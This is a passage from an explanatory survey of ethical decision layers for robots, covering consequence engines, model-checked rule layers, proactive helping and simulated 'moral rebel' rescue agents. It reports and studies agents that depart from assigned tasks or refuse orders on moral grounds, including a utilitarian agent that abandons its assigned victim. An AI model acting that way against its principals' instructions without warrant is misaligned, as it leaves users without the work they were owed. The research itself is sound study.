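Both descriptions are correct. The engine looks ahead and can divert the robot from its task unprompted, but it is still a reactive check because the controller generates its options. In the version that Dennis and colleagues verified, for example, the engine first removes every action except those that are best for people, then narrows the rest to those best for the robot. Ordinary action selection then picks whichever remaining action leads closest to the goal.

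The e-puck's controller contributed less to the rescue than the humanoid's did. It only listed thirty points on the floor, which hardly amounts to proposing a rescue, and the scoring then identified one of them as a way to save someone.

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, reversed the order of the steps. Their robot first simulates what a person may do, and searches for its own action only if the simulation ends in a collision. The setting is similar to the spill in the hall, with someone crossing a room towards a couch and a ball lying in the way. The robot treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination and tries several angles of gaze. It plans a route around only the objects the person could see, then simulates the walk with all the objects present. If the simulated person hits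 the ball, the robot tests its own moves until it finds some that would make the person change course.

Here the danger triggers the search for an option, so the robot has ethical initiative as well as look-ahead, although Zapata and colleagues present their work as artificial theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. But the robot can only move towards a visible object, and it has no speaker.

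In 167 simulated runs, the robot missed no danger, but about two in five of its alarms were false, mainly because of inaccurate shapes in the simulator and noise in the distance sensor. In a home, each false alarm would put the robot in front of someone who was in no danger. After predicting a collision, the robot took about 0.75 seconds on average to find an action, and it succeeded in 85% of those cases. The perfect detection rate should be treated with some caution because the simulated person always walked straight to the couch, and the researchers discarded 13 further runs in which the robot detected no intention and so would have missed any danger.

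Zapata and colleagues then tested people's reactions. Six volunteers steered the simulated person with a joystick. Their view hid the ball, but all of them avoided it after the robot came into sight. Five others crossed a real room while reading a paper, after being told to ignore a backpack on the floor. The robot moved next to the backpack each time. The volunteers showed varying degrees of surprise, but all continued to their chair. The samples were small, but they involved people, whereas the Bristol robots had rescued only other robots. Ten years after the experiment with two proxies, Zapata and colleagues still left open what the robot should do if two people were at risk, and said it would need a system of values to decide.

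### What the simulation leaves out

The ethical e-puck saved its proxy because the proxy was programmed to turn away from obstacles. The humanoid's proxy was likewise programmed to stop within half a metre of the robot, as the humanoid's model assumed it would. A person might trip over the robot, or step round it and continue into the puddle. Vanderelst and Winfield think an adequate model of people may be the hardest part of an ethical layer to build, although they expect a simple model to be enough for a robot with a narrow job.

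Simple models can work well when other agents barely react. In another experiment Winfield describes, a robot with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five robots that moved randomly. Robohub's *simulation based internal models for safer robots* reports that the robot's mean "danger ratio" fell from about 20% to zero, which required eight to ten simulations per time step. When Winfield's group gave consequence engines to two robots approaching each other, they passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight, and both turned the same way, like two pedestrians who keep blocking each other.

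People also predict what robots will do, and *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) argues that robots interact less efficiently if they ignore this. Its planner uses a person's movements to estimate whether they are taking account of danger, and the researchers tested it on a physical robot. In their work on household assistance, Patel and Chernova used a language model to simulate the human. After the robot moves a laptop to the sofa, for example, the model predicts whether the person would put it back, leave it there or change their plans. This captures reactions that a straight-line prediction of movement cannot, but its realism depends on the prompt, which describes the person as wanting to save effort.

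A simulation also omits whatever the robot has failed to perceive. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) gives the example of a robot that drives over an unseen bump while carrying something for a person. Its simulator did not include the bump, so its predictions did not match its sensor readings. The robot can replay the event to work out the cause, but this would not help someone who had already slipped on an unseen puddle.

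Even with a complete scene, running one simulation per action makes the outcome look more certain than it is. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) instead averages the consequences over many simulated episodes with varied physical conditions. The paper deals with questions such as whether an object will stay where a robot puts it, but the method would also work for the hall. If a person's straight path just misses the puddle, a single run gives a danger of 0. If they step into it in three out of ten varied runs, and a fall scores 10, the average is 3. Ten runs per action would also have cut the number of actions the e-puck could simulate from thirty to three.

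Another limit comes from simulating one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scenario with two proxies on a five-by-five grid and used model checking to explore it. They proved that the engine would choose an action that it predicted would end with a person in the hole only if every alternative had the same result. Even so, the second person fell with a probability of about 72%. At the start, the robot could not tell that anyone was in danger, so it moved to a corner near its goal, which left the hole between it and that person. A forecast of one move could not show that the corner was a poor place from which to help, or that the robot would have no ethical option left several moves later.

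Recent tests of robots that follow verbal instructions have begun to cover delayed harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) includes simulated tasks that a robot can finish without incident but that leave the surroundings dangerous for someone afterwards. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) found that human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of instructions with an implied harm, while automated guards caught at most 6%. The paper suggests that guards may need to reason about what an action will do, but it does not test monitors that have access to predicted consequences, leaving that for future work.

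A physical simulation cannot capture some moral considerations. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulating movement cannot establish whether an intervention threatens someone's autonomy. They also doubt that simulating flows of information would reveal the privacy risks within a small group such as a family and its health workers. If the care robot sees a resident's medical letter, simulating the robot's movements won't show whether it may tell a visiting daughter what the letter says.

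Another approach gives the robot people's preferences directly. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) uses profiles of users' circumstances and ethical priorities to settle conflicting requests. In 90 cases with ten fictional users, a simulated robot always reached the expected decision. The method therefore follows the profiles, but a test with fictional users cannot establish whether a profile captures what a real person wants.

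In some of the later trials that Winfield describes, the ethical robot also spoke to the proxy, calling out "danger!" If the proxy replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the danger.

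## Generating new actions when every proposal is harmful

The consequence engine could rescue someone only if the robot's controller had already listed a suitable move. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues published an ethical layer that can generate the move itself. It first evaluates the tasks the controller proposes, as a reactive check does. It adds and evaluates tasks of its own only when all the proposed ones would leave a person too close to danger. This gives the robot ethical initiative as well as look-ahead.

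Bremner and colleagues wanted the layer to be proactive, but they also wanted people to be able to inspect its reasoning and engineers to be able to prove that it follows the code of ethics they gave it. Because the layer generates options itself, the controller does not have to list everything the robot could do. The layer adds only a few tasks that address the danger it has just predicted.

### Four modules

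The controller's task level sends the ethical layer a set of proposed tasks, the latest sensor data and the robot's current goal. In the published demonstration, each task is a place to walk to. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each task, and an ethical decision module evaluates the predictions. If no task is acceptable, the decision module starts a planner module, which generates more tasks. The simulation module predicts the outcomes of these too, and the decision module then picks one task from the original and new proposals for the robot to carry out.

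The simulation assumes that the robot takes the shortest route round known obstacles, and that the person walks in a straight line to some object without knowing which objects are dangerous. It also assumes that both stop if they come within half a metre of each other. The module predicts the person's destination by extending a line in their direction of travel and picking the object nearest that line. For each task, it calculates how close the person and the robot would each get to danger, how far the robot would end up from its objective, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait at an interception point before the person arrived.

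Engineers could choose other measures for another setting, but each must give the robot a number it can use to compare any two tasks. Distances are easy to use this way, but a resident's dignity or consent would be much harder to express as a number.

The planner runs only if every proposed task is predicted to leave the person closer to danger than a set threshold. It searches the person's predicted path for the earliest point where the robot can intercept them, then adds two equally spaced points further along.

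Only danger to the person can start the planner, so the layer would not look for alternatives if every proposal made the robot disobey an order or destroy itself. The planner also does not run if even one proposal is acceptable. For example, if the care robot's route to the kitchen happened to block the person's way to the puddle, the robot would not check whether another position would protect them better.

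The recording module is an "ethical black box", which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It makes time-stamped records of everyone's location, the tasks under consideration and the figures for each one. It also records the decision module's reasoning, including the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, with a time stamp on every entry. If a person fell in spite of the robot's efforts, an investigator could compare their predicted path with the one they took. The investigator could also check whether the planner had offered a better task, and which comparison had ruled it out, but would need other evidence to discover a puddle that the sensors had missed.

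Some carmakers already record data from partly autonomous vehicles, but only their own experts can examine it. Bremner and colleagues think outsiders should have access to a robot's records, even if manufacturers worry about liability. They used the logs to reconstruct the decisions in their experiments, but did not test whether anyone outside the project could do the same.

### Choosing among five tasks

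Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier ethical layer combined its predictions into a single score for each option. A score makes it hard to explain why the robot chose one option over another, and arbitrary numbers make model checking difficult because they create an enormous or infinite number of cases. Bremner and colleagues therefore kept the predictions separate and wrote logical rules for comparing them.

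The team used a style of programming that describes software in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. In this robot, a belief is a stored statement, such as "the person is close to danger", and it may be false. Each rule has an instruction that the program carries out when the stored beliefs satisfy the rule's condition. The team built this style into a Python library so that roboticists, many of whom already use Python, would not have to learn a new language.

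The robot compares two tasks by rules that follow the order of Asimov's three laws. It first prefers the task that is safer for the person. If the tasks tie, it prefers the one that takes it closer to any place the person has ordered it to go. If they still tie, it prefers the one that is safer for itself.

A threshold determines what counts as a tie. Let *h*(*t*) be the person's distance from danger under task *t*, and θ the distance that counts as safe enough. Task *t*₁ is better than *t*₂ for the person if:

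*h*(*t*₁) > θ > *h*(*t*₂), or θ > *h*(*t*₁) > *h*(*t*₂)

So the robot prefers a safe task to an unsafe one, and between two unsafe tasks it prefers the one that keeps the person further from danger. Two safe tasks tie, however much their distances differ. The robot compares tasks by its own distance from danger in the same way. It also prefers tasks that bring it closer to the destination it was ordered to reach, but two tasks tie if both bring it near enough. The formal definition in the 2019 paper seems to reverse the preference, but the paper's prose is clear. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the First Law comparison in the direction given here.

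Suppose someone has ordered the care robot to take a cup to the table and is now walking towards the puddle. The controller proposes going to the table or to the counter. The thresholds are 1.5 metres from the puddle for both the person and the robot, and 0.5 metres from the table. All the distances in this example are invented.

| Task | Proposed by | Person to puddle | Robot to table | Robot to puddle |
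|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the table | Controller | 0 m | 0 m | 3.0 m |
| Go to the counter | Controller | 0 m | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Intercept at point 1 | Planner | 1.9 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Intercept at point 2 | Planner | 1.6 m | 1.8 m | 1.1 m |
| Intercept at point 3 | Planner | 1.3 m | 1.5 m | 0.8 m |

Both of the controller's tasks would let the person reach the puddle, so the planner adds the three interception points. Points 1 and 2 tie for the person's safety and rank above all the other options because they keep the person more than 1.5 metres from the puddle. Neither brings the robot within half a metre of the table, so the robot chooses point 2, which is closer to the table. It doesn't compare its own safety at the two points because the order it was given already favours point 2. Without an order, the robot would make that comparison and choose point 1, which keeps it 1.4 metres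 from the puddle instead of 1.1.

In this example, an order to deliver a cup moves the rescue 30 centimetres closer to the puddle. The rules allow this because 1.6 metres counts as safe. With a threshold of 1.7 metres, the robot would have chosen point 1 based on the person's safety alone. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. They also argue that a labelled distance is easier for people to inspect than a weight inside a formula.

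The thresholds are meant to stop small changes in sensor readings from having too much influence. They do this well when both tasks are clearly safe, but near the threshold an error of a few centimetres can still make a safe task count as unsafe. When every task is unsafe, the ordering permits no trade-offs. If one task keeps the person 41 centimetres from danger and another 40, the robot must take the first, even if that means disobeying an order and wrecking itself.

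Two further rules can settle any remaining tie. If the person is far from danger, the robot chooses the interception point where it would wait longer before the person arrives, which leaves more room for error in the predicted times. If the person is already close to danger, it chooses the shorter walk, because a humanoid robot may fall over. Both rules favor the rescue that is more likely to work, and they rank below all three laws.

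### Five trials with two humanoids

Bremner and colleagues tested the ethical layer on two NAO humanoids, one of which stood in for a person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had one dangerous and one safe object at the far end. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second. The proxy human walked at about 2 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at about 4. The layer compared its options about once a second.

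The first four trials repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments with the new layer, and the fifth introduced the tie-breaking rules.

| Trial | Proxy human | Ethical robot's assignment | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | Go to the dangerous object, without an order from the proxy | Went to the safe object |
| Obedience | Stood still | Go to the dangerous object, on the proxy's order | Went to the dangerous object |
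| Rescue | Walked towards the dangerous object | Go to the safe object | Stopped the proxy, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue before obedience | Walked towards the dangerous object | Go to the dangerous object, on the proxy's order | Stopped the proxy, then went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue with tie-breakers | Walked towards the dangerous object | Go to the safe object | Stopped the proxy nearer the danger, then went to the safe object |

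The third trial came closest to the worked example. The controller proposed walking to either object, but both options would have let the proxy get too close to danger. The planner added three points, but the furthest was also too close to danger. Of the other two, the robot chose the earlier one because it was safer for the robot itself, although it was still within the robot's own danger threshold.

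The simulator's estimates of walking time were inaccurate, so the robot reached the proxy from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The robot's target kept shifting as it updated its predictions, but it arrived in time. In the fifth trial, it was standing on the path when the proxy arrived. The team had lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre for this trial, so two points tied on every law, and the robot chose the later one because it allowed a longer wait. The interception was cleaner, but it left less room for another attempt if the proxy had kept walking.

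Each rescue ended when the proxy stopped. The robot inferred no destination for somebody standing still and treated them as safe. If a person paused and then walked on, the robot would have to detect the danger again and get back in time.

Each result comes from one demonstration, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several with the same settings. They do not report how many trials they ran or how often the robot failed. Nobody tested the layer with two people in danger, the situation in which the earlier wheeled robot had dithered.

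The rescues also looked much like those of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, whose controller had listed similar interception points. In the newer design, the ethical layer supplied the options, so an engineer could get a rescue without changing the ordinary controller.

### What the model checker proved

A trial covers only the situations researchers set up, whereas model checking explores every state a model of the software can reach and checks whether any breaks a stated rule. Bremner and colleagues applied Agent Java PathFinder, a model checker for programs that reason with beliefs and goals, only to the ethical decision module.

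When Dennis and colleagues verified the consequence engine, they found it hard to extract an accurate model from Python code that was mixed in with the rest of the robot's software. The 2019 design keeps the ethical rules separate, and a program automatically translates them into a form the model checker can run.

The model checker does not simulate a room or a person. It supplies the decision module with every possible combination of inputs and examines what the module chooses. For any two tasks, for example, the first may be better for the person, the second may be better, or they may tie. The results therefore do not depend on any assumption about how people walk. Bremner and colleagues checked a property for each of Asimov's laws:

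- If the robot selects task 1, then task 2 is not better for the person's safety.
- If the robot selects task 1 although task 2 would better fulfil the person's order, then task 1 is better for the person's safety.
- If the robot selects task 1 although task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 1 is better for the person's safety or better fulfils the order.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and the proofs took between 43 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week because there were too many combinations to check. One pair of tasks has three main comparisons with three possible results each, or 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³, or 19,683, combinations before counting walking distances and waiting times.

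Many of these combinations are impossible in practice. Task 1 may be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then best, so the decision module selects nothing. When the team tried to prove that the robot always selects some task, the model checker quickly found a counterexample.

Bremner and colleagues then assumed that the comparisons are consistent and never form a circle, which reduced the search enough for the model checker to finish. The three proofs took between 64 and 76 hours, with 1,708,076 states, and the proof that the robot always selects a task took about three days. The assumption is reasonable because real distances cannot form a circle, and the team gave an informal argument for it. They also assumed that no two tasks have the same value on any measure. If two leading tasks tied on every measure, neither would count as the best,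 so the robot would not choose either.

These proofs cover three tasks, but the robot chose among five in the rescue trial. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner generates three, but the robot also compares those with the tasks it already has. Five tasks form ten pairs, which by the same count gives 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, combinations without the added assumption.

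A short argument covers a list of any length, so this gap is less serious than it looks. The robot selects a task only if it beats every other task in the ordered comparison, which begins with the person's safety, so it cannot select a task that is less safe for the person than some alternative. Similar reasoning works for the other two properties. The model checker adds evidence that the program follows the rules this argument assumes, though so far only for two and three tasks.

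The proofs also leave out the code that measures distances and applies thresholds. The model checker takes the result of each comparison as an input. If a programmer had copied the reversed definition into the robot, sending the person into the puddle would have counted as better for them. All three proofs would still have succeeded, because the robot would still have chosen the task labelled "better". The trials are some evidence against this error, because a robot with it would not have rescued the proxy. The proofs also apply to a translated model of the rules, so for full assurance Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

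### Wrong beliefs and wrong rules

Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can guarantee that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They aim instead to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the care robot wrongly infers that the person is heading for the sofa, it will believe they are safe and carry on fetching the cup, which is the correct choice by the standard of the proof.

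Forming accurate beliefs about a situation may be harder for a robot than choosing a good action. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out in *Machine Ethics*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, that a robot can't easily recognise that a person is at risk, even in a controlled environment. The risk also depends on who the person is and who else is there. A wet floor is more dangerous for a frail resident than for a fit one, and a nurse standing nearby may make the robot's help unnecessary. The 2019 layer applies the same threshold in all these cases.

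A robot may also have correct beliefs and follow its rules perfectly, but have the wrong rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a simulated smart home that could turn on its lights and start an evacuation. The house applied the doctrine of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers assigned a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity. During a fire at night, people would need the lights to find their way out, so having the lights on counted as a bad effect used as a means to a good one, and the house ruled out the evacuation.

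Each of these values looks sensible, and a resident could have approved them all without foreseeing the result. Dennis and Fisher admit that the system's developers had missed the problem and at first could not agree on a solution. They now favour treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it would no longer be part of the means of escape.

Engineers can look for such mistakes by choosing situations in which the right action is clear and proving that the system always takes it. For the smart home, this meant checking that the system evacuates the home whenever there is a fire, day or night. In earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, Dennis, Fisher and others checked every combination of a few possible landing sites. They confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road, which risked damaging infrastructure, only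 if no empty field was available. This method can find mistakes only in situations that somebody thinks to check.

Another approach is to ask ethicists about a machine's decisions. Winfield and colleagues recount that the Andersons put GenEth's choices to a panel of five, whose agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. They agreed least about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that such a test leaves out the reasoning behind the decisions, and they advocate verification instead. But verifying the smart home against the doctrine of double effect would have confirmed that it was working correctly, while an ethicist who heard about the fire would probably have noticed the mistake.

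For the spill in the hall, an engineer might want to prove that the robot always protects the person if it can. The 2019 proofs don't show this because they cover only the robot's choice from the planner's list of tasks. The robot picks the best task on the list, but the list may not include a good one.

### Replacing the planner's heuristic

Bremner and colleagues regard the planner as the main limitation of their design. It uses a rule of thumb they wrote for this one scene, which is to keep a person from danger by standing somewhere on their path. They say the rule does not generalise well, and they doubt that it finds the best solution even in their own arena. It would never lead the care robot to call out, switch on a light or put a chair in front of the puddle. It also would not help if the person were about to take the wrong medicine, because there would be no path to block.

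They suggest replacing the heuristic with Bayesian optimisation. This method would simulate a few options, use the results to estimate how good the untested ones are likely to be, and then choose what to simulate next. It could find useful positions that no programmer had thought of. But it needs a single score for each option, and Bremner and colleagues had given up single scores to make the robot's choices easier to explain and verify. They recognise that designing a score that reflects the ordered comparison would be a challenge.

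However, the score would only have to guide the search, and the decision module could still make the final choice by its ordered rules. A poor score might keep a good option off the list, but it could not make the robot choose a worse option over a better one on the list. Engineers could improve the planner in this way without repeating the proofs for the decision module, as long as the list had no more tasks than they had checked.

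Later researchers have developed more general ways of finding actions. Zapata and colleagues' care robot searches for its own moves, but only among moves towards objects. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that does not depend on a rule of thumb for a particular scene. A designer describes the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability of every result. The planner then searches for a policy that specifies what to do in each situation at each point in time, and it can evaluate policies by more than one moral theory.

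In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. His next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A planner that looked only one hour ahead would calculate his chance of survival as 40%. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both he and Carla survive; otherwise, one or both of them die.

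This planner can combine actions into a sequence that nobody wrote in advance. A care robot might put down the cup, turn on the light and walk over to the person. But the designer still has to supply the individual actions, including "take Carla's insulin", and estimate how likely each result is. In the hall example, the designer would have to include calling out as an action and specify how often people respond.

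Language models may make part of this preparation easier. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model helps to write the ethical rules for a general-purpose planner. An expert describes the task and chooses broad principles, such as privacy or doing good, and the language model turns them into specific rules. The expert then reviews the rules and sets their priority before the planner uses them. The prototype reduces the work of writing rules by hand, but the expert still has to describe the problem to the planner.

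Researchers still build ethical components that only choose among existing options. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Alice wants a robot to take her and her child to a toilet, while Bob, who is elderly, wants to go to the pharmacy. The robot compares the two requests from each person's point of view, revealing one more fact about their circumstances in each round, and reaches a decision within 1.5 seconds. If it finds no agreement, it uses a default such as serving whoever came first. It does not look for an action that neither of them requested.

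Buyukgoz and colleagues criticise the 2019 layer for a different reason. They think its generality is limited because it generates new plans only when the existing ones fail its ethical rules. Their method does not consider ethics, but it looks for opportunities to act whether or not another plan has failed.

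## Helping unasked without abandoning the assigned task

The system that Buyukgoz and colleagues built looks for ways to help each time the situation in a home changes. It can work out what a person is trying to do and help them do it, or predict what may happen and act to prevent bad outcomes.

### Intentions and possible futures

To recognise an intention, the robot needs a list of goals the person might have and a description of what each one requires. A planner calculates the shortest way for the person to reach each goal from the current situation. The robot assumes that the person wants whichever goal has the fewest steps left, but does not guess if two goals tie. Once it has identified a goal, the robot takes the next step for the person, or tells them to take it if the robot can't.

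In Buyukgoz and colleagues' example, a person at home may be about to go hiking, walk the dog, watch television or read. When they pick up a backpack, hiking becomes the nearest goal, so the robot fetches their water bottle. Once they also have a compass, the robot tells them they are ready to leave. This method includes no forecast, so if hail were on its way, a robot that relied on the method alone would still encourage the person to go out.

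In the second method, equilibrium maintenance, the robot lists every state that could arise within a set number of steps if it did nothing, including the results of anything the person might do. It then scores its actions with the opportunity formulas applied earlier to the spill. Each formula takes the smaller of two numbers, the undesirability of the present or a possible future state and the benefit of acting. The seven types of opportunity differ in when the undesirable state occurs, when the robot would act, and whether the condition must hold in one possible future or in all of them.

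The robot then measures how far the present state *s* is from equilibrium, looking up to *K* steps ahead:

Eq(*s*, *K*) = 1 − the largest opportunity of any type, for any action, at any step from 0 to *K*

A value of 1 means no available action would improve the situation. If the value is lower, the robot chooses the action with the largest opportunity.

In the hiking example, the robot looks two steps ahead. When the person has the backpack and compass, the current state's desirability is 1.0, but two steps later they could be outdoors in hail (0.0) or rain (0.4). The published figures imply that a warning would have a benefit of 1.0. The warning's opportunity score is then min(1 − 0.0, 1.0) = 1.0 for hail and min(1 − 0.4, 1.0) = 0.6 for rain. Both exceed the 0.5 for telling the person that they are ready to leave, so the robot warns them. If they ignore the warning, the robot repeats it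 at the next step.

To score both methods on one scale, the robot temporarily lowers the desirability of a state in which the person's intention is unfulfilled and raises the desirability of the state its help would bring about. The size of these adjustments is arbitrary. Earlier in the example, the robot fetched the water bottle because that scored 0.5 and clearing the dirty dishes scored 0.4. Buyukgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would have cleared the dishes instead if its designer had minded dirty dishes more.

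Equilibrium maintenance is more general than the 2019 planner because it can improve on a situation that is already acceptable. The same feature could make a robot a nuisance. The method sets no minimum value for an opportunity to be worth acting on, and in the example fetching any object at all scored 0.01. *MindHelper* (2026), a benchmark in simulated environments, tests whether a robot can decide if somebody needs help, when to step in and what to do, and otherwise stay silent.

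Buyukgoz and colleagues ran their example through a computer console, without a physical robot. The robot's only purpose was to help one person, so it never had to interrupt one job to do another.

### Five agents with an assigned rescue

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) starts with an agent that already has orders. The software uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into simpler ones until it has a list of actions. A simulated drone with orders to reach a distant cell might have the list "move up one cell, then reach the destination from there". Before each action, the program checks whether the drone is in a forbidden zone and whether the next move would take it into one. One version of the drone stops and waits for new orders if it finds that it is in violation. Another replaces the forbidden move with the permitted one that ends closest to the destination.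 Neither version takes on unassigned tasks.

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) also let the agent add tasks. In their simulation, a rescue vehicle moves across a grid with victims, hazardous cells and a safe haven. The user assigns it one victim, whom it must pick up before a deadline and deliver to the haven. It can carry two people at once, so it may have room for someone else on the way.

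The researchers compared five agents that share the same planner and differ only in how they may change the task list. "Deontic" means based on duties and prohibitions, which here amount to staying out of hazards.

| Agent | How it changes its task list |
|---|---|
| Amoral | It makes no changes |
| Utilitarian | It inserts the rescue of a nearby victim if this raises its utility score |
| Deontic | It replaces the next move if another move would avoid a hazard |
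| Utilitarian-deontic | It inserts a rescue if this raises the score and the hazard rule allows it |
| Dutiful | It inserts a rescue on the same conditions, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and at most once per mission |

An agent considers an extra rescue only if it is about to move, has room on board and is within five cells of a waiting victim who is not in a hazard. If it accepts, it puts "go to this victim" and "pick this victim up" at the front of its plan. It then rebuilds the rest of the plan from the new position, normally to resume the assigned rescue and return to the haven. This is ethical initiative because the user never asked for the extra rescue and the original plan had not failed.

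The utility of a state is:

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

"Rescued", "carrying" and "dead" are numbers of victims. The agent compares its current utility with the utility it would have just after picking up the extra victim. If she is four clear cells away, the agent would gain 50 for carrying her and lose 4 for time. The net gain is 46, so it accepts.

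In Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, who is at the far side of the grid. Sheila and Max also need help. The amoral agent drives straight towards John through the hazards. The utilitarian agent also drives through hazards, but it turns aside for Sheila and misses John's deadline. The deontic agent takes a longer, clear route and rescues only John. The utilitarian-deontic agent takes a clear route to Sheila but also misses John's deadline. The dutiful agent works out that it can't collect Sheila and still reach John in time, so it goes to John first. Having kept its commitment, it then picks up Max.

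An example with invented numbers shows where the agents differ. Suppose the deadline is 45 time units and 20 have passed. John is 18 moves away, Sheila is 4 moves away, and the trip from Sheila to John takes 22. The vehicle reaches John at 20 + 18 = 38 if it goes straight to him, but at 20 + 4 + 22 = 46, one unit too late, if it picks up Sheila first. The utilitarian-deontic agent still accepts the detour, because its score rises by 46. John's death would subtract 100 points, but the calculation stops when the agent picks up Sheila, and John is still alive then.

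All the victims in the experiment had the same deadline, so the agent could only pick up an extra victim before the assigned one died. The penalty for deaths could therefore never count against a detour. This makes the utilitarian agent a poor representative of utilitarianism, because a utilitarian would count John's death whenever it came.

### What happened on 1,000 grids

The researchers generated 1,000 random grids of 20 by 20 cells, each with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells and a deadline of 45 time units. Every agent ran on every grid under two conditions. In the first, moving into a hazardous cell took six time units instead of one. In the second, it took the usual one unit but still counted as breaking the rule.

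| Agent | Assigned rescues completed, hazards slow | Assigned rescues completed, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | The lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low, but above the utilitarian agent | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

When hazards added no extra time, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 victims per grid, including assigned victims, and the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.361. Over 1,000 grids, the dutiful agent therefore saved 811 assigned victims and 729 others, while the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 507 assigned victims and 854 others. By protecting the assigned rescue, the dutiful agent saved 304 more assigned victims but 125 fewer others.

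Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a distinct part of "moral rebellion", their term for departing from an assigned task on moral grounds. The experiment only partly supports this, because the dutiful agent also looks further ahead than the other agents. Its extra check covers the whole detour to John, whereas the utility calculation stops once Sheila is on board. An agent without special loyalty to John might have done as well if it had estimated how many people would be alive when the mission ended.

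Hazards slowed the agents down, which made obeying the rule look better than it was. The amoral agent lost time in hazards and completed fewer assigned rescues than the deontic agent, even though assigned rescues were its only goal. The utilitarian agent entered hazards most often and took the longest. The dutiful agent saved the most victims on average and finished much sooner than the utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents.

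Without the time penalty, the amoral agent rescued the assigned victim on every grid. The longest trip, from corner to corner, takes 38 moves, so a vehicle that drove straight to the victim could not miss the deadline. The deontic and dutiful agents failed on 19% of the same grids, probably because some victims were inside hazard zones, which covered up to 80 of the 400 cells, and the rule kept the agents out. If so, a perfect record of avoiding hazards would include leaving people in the fire or flood, which is a serious fault in a rule for a rescue vehicle.

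A grid like this can't show whether a robot would recognise an emergency. The program supplies the position of each victim, the extent of each hazard and the time remaining, and every victim wants to be rescued. The rules for changing the task list are also written specifically for victims and hazards, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that engineers would have to write new ones for any other kind of work. Someone would have to write a rule about people and puddles before the care robot could stop for the person in the hall.

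Assigned and extra rescues both save a life, so the dutiful agent never has to compare their importance. In a home, though, most assigned tasks are minor. If the care robot had promised the cup within a minute, and stopping to help would make it late, the dutiful agent's check would have it continue to the kitchen while the person slipped. The check works better for a commitment with time to spare, such as medicine that a resident needs within the hour. For the cup, the robot would need a way to weigh its commitments against the harm it could prevent.

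After a detour, the robot also has to finish what it was doing. In the simulation, this only meant calculating a new route. A care robot may have to retrieve a cup it put down in another room, or find a resident who has moved. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies navigating agents that carry out an instruction that interrupts their task and must then resume the task from wherever they are. It reports that earlier navigation benchmarks did not test this systematically.

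### Refusing an order and starting a rescue

An agent that refuses to drive through a hazard and one that stops for Sheila both depart from the user's expectations, but they need different abilities. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) call rebellion reactive if someone else begins the exchange, such as by making a request that the agent rejects, and proactive if the agent begins it by objecting, unasked, to how others are behaving. A proactive rebel might therefore object without helping anyone.

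Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, developed a robot that can refuse orders and explain why. They list five conditions for accepting one. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically capable of it and be able to do it at that moment, given its other goals. Its social role must oblige it to comply, and the task must not violate a norm. For the last two conditions, the software uses this rule, where α is the robot and φ the goal:

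if obl(α, φ) and not per(α, ¬φ), then goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts the goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. An order from a supervisor creates an obligation, unless only an administrator may set that goal. If the goal might harm anyone, including the robot, the robot has permission not to pursue it.

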